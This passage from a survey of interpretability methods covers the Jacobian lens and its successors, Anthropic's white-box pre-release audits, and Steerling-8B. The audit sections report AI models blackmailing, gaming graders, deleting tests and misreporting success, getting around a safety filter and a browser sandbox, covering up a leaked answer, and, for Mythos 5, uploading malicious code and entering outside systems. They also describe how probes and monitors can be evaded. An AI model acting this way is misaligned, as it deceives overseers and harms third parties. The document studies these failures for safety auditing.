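| Translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, sonnets | Well below intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| Questions with an unstated intermediate step | Near zero under the heaviest ablation |

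Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, probably because the text then held the intermediate results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that remain. The poor trivia scores suggest the model keeps this ability mainly when it can choose from given answers.

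A model can also use information that never appears in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model how long a line was. Swapping the numbers in the forties for the corresponding ones in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but did not change where it broke lines.

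In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the J-space during both kinds of task, but only answering questions about the language depended on it. A word's presence in the readout therefore does not prove that the model is using it for the current task.

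Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", but they cannot predict which ones will. This matters for safety because a model that has practised a bad behaviour often enough might carry it out without using the J-space.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels with the human brain but also important differences, such as Claude's lack of a body and lasting memories (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

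### "Fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5 in the scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about its own planned shutdown. The lens had shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

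To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 related words, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Said it was a test | Attempted blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact model | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

In most runs without these directions, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test. But a developer who had seen only the 180 normal runs would have missed the 7 percent.

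Nanda is cautious about this result because removing the direction for "test" may simply make the model less likely to write the word, and a model that has not written "this is a test" may then behave differently. The intact model's runs provide some evidence against this explanation. In 29 percent of them, about 52, the model did not say it was in a test, and it never attempted blackmail in those either. If its true rate of blackmail in such runs were 7 percent, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent runs would be only about 2 percent. Nanda also expects some real effect to remain, though its size is uncertain.

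In other audits, the J-lens showed words that would have helped an investigator. In one, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. As the model read the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model thought the results were a *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on first reading the transcript, and considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

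In one test, Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. "Realistic" appeared in the readout as it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Readouts like these still need interpretation. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected the rigged code tool's wrong output, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned that output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word might have taken it as a sign of planned deception.

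### Readouts from two misaligned models

Nobody knows for certain what the real models in these audits were "thinking", so Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have flaws.

The first model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained on documents about ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on code, and finally with safety training that removed the bad behaviour from ordinary chats but not from agentic coding. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" near the start of its replies. These words were frequent in the misaligned model and almost absent from a normal one. They were already common after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning. The safety training reduced them but did not remove them.

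The signal appeared only on coding prompts and was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I". Nanda is not very impressed by this case because such broad misalignment is probably easy to detect with other methods.

The second was the model from the auditing game, which had a hidden objective to exploit the biases of reward models. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even after a question such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a normal model, or in the misaligned model under the logit lens. An auditor could get this clue without the training documents, which the teams that won the original game needed.

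Nanda finds this result very impressive but doubts that it would carry over fully to flaws that arise naturally, because narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time. The researchers also knew which two words to look for. In the example readouts, those words appeared among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which an auditor without that knowledge might have found just as interesting.

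Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. Nanda judges that the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings. The lens did much worse at explaining why a model had switched languages or cheated on a task. Nanda treats the comparison as noisy because the correct explanations were partly uncertain.

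### Single words, noisy layers and two improved lenses

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A concept that can't be expressed in a few tokens may not show up at all. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If it lists "user", "lie" and "assistant", the reader can't tell from the list who is lying to whom. Gurnee and colleagues have tried directions for longer phrases, but expect that others can improve on them.

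In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. Either the model has no concepts there that it could put into words, or the lens fails to read them. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map, and this approximation is probably worse the more layers it replaces.

*R-Lens*, a 2026 follow-up, offers evidence that the Jacobian lens is at fault. The R-lens leaves the model's computation unchanged but calculates the effects of small changes differently. Many models, for example, use the function SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z). At z = −2, its output is about −0.24 and its ordinary gradient is about −0.09. The R-lens treats the sigmoid as a constant, so it instead uses the output divided by the input, about 0.12. It also treats the scale in each normalisation step as a constant and splits the effect evenly where the model multiplies two signals. These rules reduce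 the errors that build up as the calculation passes back through many layers.

On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. For "Michael Jordan", the R-lens found "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions. This is important evidence because a lens that only listed associated words would probably not find directions the model depends on. The R-lens's improvement over the J-lens was largest in the biggest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and absent in the smallest ones.

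The *J++ lens*, which Anthropic described in October 2026, includes the R-lens rules and also changes how the average works. The J-lens gives every token position the same weight, although some positions have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian J_c for each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

J = Σ w_c J_c

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. A final filter removes meaningless tokens. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other two lenses. But it still applies one linear map per layer and outputs a list of single tokens, so it does not solve the problems with phrases and relations.

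### Nanda's replication

Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and Nanda's group tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B before writing the review. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up, although the individual results are mixed.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Using English concepts for prompts in other languages | Replicated |
| Recognising the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
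| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Questions with an unstated intermediate step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning rhymes, multi-step arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The last two rows concern some of the strongest evidence that Claude uses the J-space for reasoning. Nanda suspects that the factual questions were too easy, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris, and that the other failures could be due to mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for multi-step reasoning is still much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

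The method may also need a fairly large model. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in which the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers. Using five times as much text to compute the Jacobians made almost no difference.

Nanda's group also made a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues. When the researchers steered against these tokens, the model recognised puns less often. This suggests that Claude may also have such concepts but no single English token that would reveal them. The finding is preliminary because the group chose prompts in which the tokens were prominent.

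Such experiments are easy to repeat because a lens takes few prompts and little computing time. Ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and computing a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an interactive website, soon offered the method for ten more open models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses, each computed from 25 prompts.

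Nanda expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for audits of Gemini, mainly at the start of an investigation, when auditors need ideas about why a model did something strange. It will miss important things and produce many false positives, so auditors should confirm its suggestions by other means. If the lens showed signs of evaluation awareness that the model had not mentioned, Nanda would think it moderately more likely that the model knew it was being evaluated.

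In a comment under *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a reader describes a small test of whether the lens could detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B silently followed a hint. The lens did no better than chance on control examples, where there was no hidden behaviour to detect. On the real examples it scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

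## Internal checks around a release: Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Most alignment tests in Anthropic's system cards are *black-box*, meaning the testers look only at what the model writes and does. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* added a *white-box* audit, which also examined the model's activations. As far as Anthropic knows, nobody had audited a leading model this way before its release.

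### Which features grew during Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic compared two snapshots from the normal training of Sonnet 4.5, whereas OpenAI had compared GPT-4o with versions it had deliberately made worse. One snapshot came from early in *post-training*, the stage that turns a pretrained network into an assistant, and the other was the finished model. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. It then ran both snapshots on several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased from the early snapshot to the finished model.

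One set consisted of *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The feature that increased most on these prompts responds to fake or suspicious content. It also ranked first on scenarios about sabotaging research, third on financial crimes and fifth on blackmail. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on some of the tests. Hardly anything changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

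A model that writes "this looks like a test" will activate features for fakery as it processes its own words, so higher activation of these features could be a side effect of the model's output. For the honeypots, the team avoided this problem by measuring activations only on the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots.

The weakening of some features was more encouraging. These included one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs.

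The team also exaggerated the difference between two models' predictions. For each candidate for the next token, it computed

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

Suppose the word "test" has a score of 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, and the only other candidate word has a score of 3 in both. The probability of "test" is then 12 percent in the old model and 27 percent in the new one. With α = 1, its amplified score is 3 and its probability is 50 percent. When the team amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, more replies included a statement that the model was in a test, and the statement often came earlier. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 tends towards this conclusion even in some replies that never mention it.

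### Suppressing the recognition of a test

If Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, its test results overstate how well it behaves outside tests. To measure this effect, the team chose 14 directions that might represent recognising a test. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had grown. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The team then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

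| Scenarios | Unmodified model said it was a test | Unmodified model misbehaved | Model misbehaved with a direction suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering in any direction might confuse a model enough to make it misbehave. The team therefore also steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength. These reduced the remarks about testing less than the chosen directions did, and never led to misbehaviour on the honeypots. The control is less exact for the four directions from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied. The 9 percent figure is the highest from 14 attempts, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical direction.

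In one honeypot, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Normally it refused, without saying that the situation might be a test. When the team steered the model to suppress the difference between "testing" and "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may normally have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the steered model also deleted the files without any written deliberation, which is unusual, so the steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

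The team also ran longer conversations in which an AI auditor invented the scenarios. When the team suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained a content filter on private user data marked "Do Not Use", while writing that this broke the rules. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model going along with a bad situation or instruction, and it did not start to pursue aims of its own.

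Steering shows what a feature can do, but not how much it matters in normal use. The team therefore analysed 1,000 unsteered replies to the honeypots from an earlier snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among replies that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so the features explain only a small part of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about the same model with the J-lens.

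Even with the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on fewer honeypots than the unmodified Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. Sonnet 4's rate on research sabotage was over 40 percent. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its principles. None of the features that grew concerned deception or secrecy, though the company acknowledges that its search could have missed such features.

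### Screening training transcripts for Mythos Preview

The Sonnet 4.5 audit compared snapshots on prompts the auditors chose. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from April 2026, Anthropic also searched the model's training for problems. In much of post-training, the model attempts tasks that a program or another model grades, and this produces more transcripts than people can read.

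The team listed concepts such as cheating, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and an automated procedure found SAE features for them. At regular intervals, it sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation. The team flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1 percent compared with a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those with a harmless explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. People read the most worrying ones.

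The second stage is essential because the first flags so many transcripts. If the team tracked 50 features and they were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Long transcripts also have more chances to reach a high value, as in the search for cyberattacks on Gemini. The features therefore mainly helped the team decide which transcripts to read first, and the evidence of misbehaviour came from the transcripts themselves.

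In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work, which it eventually found. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run system commands instead. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

Anthropic gave the model a task that required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without the tool to do so. As the model considered emptying the files instead, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. It went on to empty them, which solved the task, so a grader would probably have rewarded it, and a reviewer who saw only the empty files would have had little reason to worry. Anthropic worried that rewarding this could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally important,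 which might make it less obedient elsewhere. This would be the same kind of side effect as emergent misalignment.

The label does not prove that the model felt guilty or thought its action was wrong. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but explanations from the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the request as legitimate. Anthropic thinks both readings are correct, and that the model represented that it was getting around a check but did not consider this wrong. The filter blocked the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

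Internal evidence can also count in a model's favour. In one session, the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, so the broad search was probably an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. The internal evidence was more useful for judging the search than for detecting the cover-up, because the model wrote openly in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

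### Calmer and more destructive

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that users had not authorised, such as overwriting a colleague's code or changing a live database in response to a question. To find out why, the team took sessions from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue each one many times. The team then steered the model with a large set of emotion directions, character traits and SAE features.

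| Steering towards | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The first two results are surprising, since steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation had made it more likely to cheat and blackmail. The team's explanation is that positive emotions encourage the model to act at once, while negative ones lead it to stop and think about the risks. This fits the activations from unsteered sessions, where positive emotions were more active, and negative emotions and careful traits less active, before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think. A developer who tried to make the model safer by making it calmer might have made it less safe.

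Steering with a feature for "unsafe and risky code" had even less intuitive effects. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. Steering away from the feature reduced this behaviour because the model no longer considered extracting the credentials and used ordinary methods instead. Steering moderately towards the feature also reduced it, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. For some other behaviours, a little steering towards a similar feature made the bad action more common, and stronger steering made it rarer.

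Anthropic believes that such features represent both an idea and disapproval of it, with the idea more prominent at low steering strength and the disapproval dominating at high strength. The ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code feature partly support this. All were negative and intense, including "disgusted" and "enraged", but their cosine similarity to the feature was at most 0.13 (1 would mean identical directions). Even if this explanation is wrong, a steering experiment at only one strength can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a feature causes a behaviour.

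The team was much less successful at explaining how post-training had changed the model. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became more common, while deception and destructive actions became slightly rarer. But the effect of a given feature on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activity could not explain a rise in the behaviour. Searching the text of the training data for commands typical of the bad behaviour sometimes worked better. As in the auditing game, it was hard to find a method more useful than access to the training data.

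### "No_macro_used" and the unmentioned grader

In another training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and, at the top of its script, set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". The variable did nothing. The model never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's explanations at these tokens described the variable as a "compliance marker" and a trick to mislead programs that check the code.

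The variable itself is strong evidence that the model was trying to mislead someone, since it is hard to think of an honest reason to include it. The explanations add a plausible account of whom. Anthropic did not test whether these internal representations caused the model to write the line, and the verbalizer might have inferred the motive from the variable's name, as a human reader would.

In a second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its written reasoning never referred to grading, but the verbalizer's explanations did on about 10 percent of tokens, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests. However, the system prompt had already brought up grading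 by stating that most of the reward would come from fixing the tests. The SAE found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. The team trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small.

The team used the same methods to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised tests. They discarded audit scenarios that mentioned evaluation and applied the verbalizer at the start of each reply. About 7.6 percent of the replies showed some recognition of a test, mostly unspoken, and 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In real coding sessions at Anthropic, 7 of about 2,700 replies (0.3 percent) showed recognition. A linear probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, which is a reason to doubt the exact percentages.

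Suppressing the recognition of tests had a modest effect, as in Sonnet 4.5. An early version of Mythos Preview became more willing to help with misuse, but it still misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The team's comparison directions, taken from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", had smaller effects or none.

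### Internal evidence after real incidents

In 2026, four of Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and none of these checks had prepared the company for it. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

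Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models said about this. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Internal evidence would clearly be useful to investigators who want to know whether a model believes what it says.

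The team used NLAs and a *template lens*, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" were prominent in the T-lens at 11.6 percent of tokens where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. The model also called its environment simulated during 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), an NLA explanation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

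The 19 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLAs produce the same description for sessions that really are simulated. The tools also detected signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told investigators that its actions were harmless. But a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the content of the answer, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive and says it only weakly suggests that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express.

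Behavioural experiments were more informative. The team showed each piece of evidence from the session separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the evidence to be real in about 1 percent of cases. The team also edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model acted outside its test environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

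The assessment concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. That conclusion does not depend on the NLAs or the T-lens. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, partly because researchers have more experience with them, and is less certain about edited transcripts and interpretability.

When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat it as if nothing real was at stake. A monitor that reads activations would not have to rely on the model's written account, although nobody has shown that one would have caught this incident. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it in tests.

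### Unspoken awareness in Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. By then, the internal check had become a routine score. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10 for whether the audited model recognized that it was being tested. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects this recognition to something the audited model chose or did.

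cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the shares of transcripts with a score of at least 6 from the system card.

| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, which counts single replies and does not require any link to a choice. A long transcript has many replies, and one such reply may be enough to give the transcript a high score.

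cheema objects that the system card says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or amount. The complaint is fair. A model may recognise a test and act exactly as it would otherwise, or it may behave much better than it would in real use, and the 43 percent is compatible with both. The scoring rule does ask for a connection to a choice, but that connection is a judge's interpretation of the readouts. For Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic had suppressed the relevant directions and measured the difference. Those experiments were imperfect, but they gave an estimate of how far the test results could be trusted.

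### From complete understanding to practical questions

The Sonnet 4.5 audit team answered part of a practical question without having to understand the whole model. Its tools were fairly simple, some of them no more than the difference between two prompts. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made this kind of work its strategy in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI.

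One reason was disappointment with earlier methods, including the SAEs that had performed worse than linear probes at detecting harmful prompts. Another was that researchers can easily persuade themselves they have understood something when they haven't. The team therefore recommends measuring progress on a *proxy task*, a concrete test that stands in for the real goal, such as finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a model. It also recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting the model and reading its reasoning.

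Anthropic's audits have a similar practical focus. After the audit of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic called for more applied interpretability research of this kind and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety testing. Some practical questions are still hard to answer with these tools. In the study of Mythos Preview, for example, the team struggled to trace changes in behaviour during training to particular features.

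The best argument for still seeking complete understanding is that partial methods cannot show that something is absent. The Sonnet 4.5 audit found no growing features for deception, but its dictionary may have lacked an entry for them, and the SAE for Mythos Preview apparently did lack one for graders. Proxy tasks are similarly limited because they measure how well a method finds flaws that researchers already know how to create, while the most dangerous flaw in a future model may be one nobody has thought to plant. If researchers could account for everything a network computes, they could notice a part that has no innocent explanation without knowing in advance what to look for. They could also tell whether a repair removed the cause of a problem or only the symptom that the test measures.

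Pragmatists can reply that a method which explains most of a model can still miss a dangerous exception, and that developers have to decide about releases now. This is a strong reason to use partial methods today, but a weaker reason to stop working on the full problem, because developers will have a greater need to rule out dangerous exceptions as models become more capable.

### Training on the signals used for an audit

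If a developer trains a model to keep the reading of a deception-detecting feature or probe low, the model can lower the reading without becoming honest. Suppose a probe measures only the first entry of an activation. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, a deceptive one earns 1.5, and training subtracts the probe's reading from the reward.

| Behaviour | Activation | Probe reading | Reward after the penalty |
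| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Deceptive, represented as before | (2, 0) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Deceptive, represented in another direction | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.5 |

The third option earns the highest reward. If training leads to it, the developer has a deceptive model and a probe that no longer works, and may take the probe's low reading as proof of success. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward.

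For Mythos Preview, Anthropic never used feature activations directly as a training signal. It did sometimes use features to find problems in training, such as a faulty task, and then fix them. This puts much less pressure on the features than training on them directly would. For example, choosing the best of 16 training runs by an audit score provides at most four bits of information (2⁴ = 16), while a penalty can affect the model at each of thousands of training steps. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the audit looks clean is still slowly selecting for models that pass it.

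Those who favour training on internal signals reply that ordinary training has the same weakness. A model that loses reward for visibly bad answers may learn to hide them better, and a signal from inside the model might at least target the cause. A model may also learn to behave well more easily than it learns to hide a representation, especially if the developer keeps retraining the probe. Supporters propose keeping some detection methods out of training and using them to check whether the model has improved or only moved the feature. In the example, a second probe that measures the other entry would expose the deception.

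This research programme is reasonable, and it is safer to try on today's small models than on a future one that everybody depends on. But the check works only if the reserved methods fail in different ways from the method used in training. Two probes trained on the same examples may well detect nearly the same direction, in which case a change that defeats one would also defeat the other.

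## Models designed so that their features can be read

Researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders and lenses to look for features in models that were not trained to make their features readable. Some researchers instead change the training to make features easier to read. In 2025, OpenAI trained small transformers with so few connections that people could trace some of their computations by hand. In 2026, Guide Labs released a language model that produces its words through a layer of named concepts.

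### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model, and that if it always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the people affected cannot tell which group they are in.

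Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Some American courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a model with three rules predicted arrests within two years about as well as COMPAS did. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules and point out a mistake in the record. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

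Inputs such as age and prior offences have a clear meaning before training. But a language model receives only text, so a readable version first needs a set of concepts for describing that text.

### How Steerling-8B chooses a word

In 2020 Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them. For example, a model might check a knee X-ray for bone spurs and then use that finding to grade the arthritis. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with about eight billion parameters.

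Steerling has a *concept module* between the last layer, which produces the vector h, and the unembedding matrix, which scores each token. The module contains 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training, and 101,196 unknown ones, which the model learned without labels. Each concept has a learned direction and, at each token, an activation between 0 and 1. With k and K for the activations and directions of known concepts, and u and U for those of unknown ones, the module writes h as

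h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + ε

The residual ε is whatever the concepts fail to capture. If W_y is the unembedding matrix's row for token y, the token's score is

score(y) = Σ k_i (K_i·W_y) + Σ u_j (U_j·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose h = (4, 3) and the word "goal" has the row (1, 0.5).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Football", activation 0.9, direction (3, 1) | (2.7, 0.9) | 3.15 |
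| An unknown concept, activation 0.5, direction (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| Residual | (0.3, 1.1) | 0.85 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 5.5 |

Removing "football" lowers the score by exactly 3.15, as long as the residual stays the same. If the module recalculated the residual, it would add the 3.15 back.

The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the others, so they would do so even with random directions. The breakdown is informative only if training gives the concepts their intended meanings and keeps the residual small. Guide Labs therefore adds penalties for missing the labelled concepts, for a large residual and for overlap between the known and unknown parts.

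Steerling is a *diffusion* language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. Because the model was trained on masked words, a developer can compare a word in the prompt with its masked version without giving the model an unfamiliar input, which helps to show which words mattered.

Guide Labs opened Clarity, its platform for using Steerling, by invitation in June 2026. Plant and Guo (2026) call it a research preview in *Introducing Clarity*. Steerling's tools can list the prompt words, concepts and training texts connected with a passage of output. In February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) described these texts as the training data that "drove" the output. The technical paper makes the much weaker claim that the texts are similar to the output.

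### Where the names come from

Guide Labs built its list of concepts by having a language model tag 44 million passages of text. The team grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the remaining clusters, and a smaller model used them to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels apply to whole passages, so training has to combine the activations of individual tokens. If a concept has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, the module calculates the probability that the passage contains it as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single activation near 1 brings this probability close to 1.

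Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators only the words most characteristic of a concept's passages. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for human-written names and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts.

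This is evidence that the names describe the training passages well, but the trained model could still use a concept in a way that doesn't match its name. As a partial check, a language model rated how well each concept's name fits the words that the concept promotes. The average rating for the final model was 3.81 out of 5.

The list is also poorly suited to an alignment audit. About 33,600 of the concepts concern the content of a text and about 80 concern its tone, while only 8 are "alignment-relevant". An auditor worried about deception would find thousands of scientific topics but very few concepts about the model's own conduct.

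### How much bypasses the named concepts

Guide Labs measures the concept module's share of a prediction as a fraction of the total absolute contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. In the example above, the share is (3.15 + 1.5) / 5.5, or about 85 percent. The actual average was 87.6 percent before instruction tuning, the training that teaches the model to follow requests, and 89.3 percent after.

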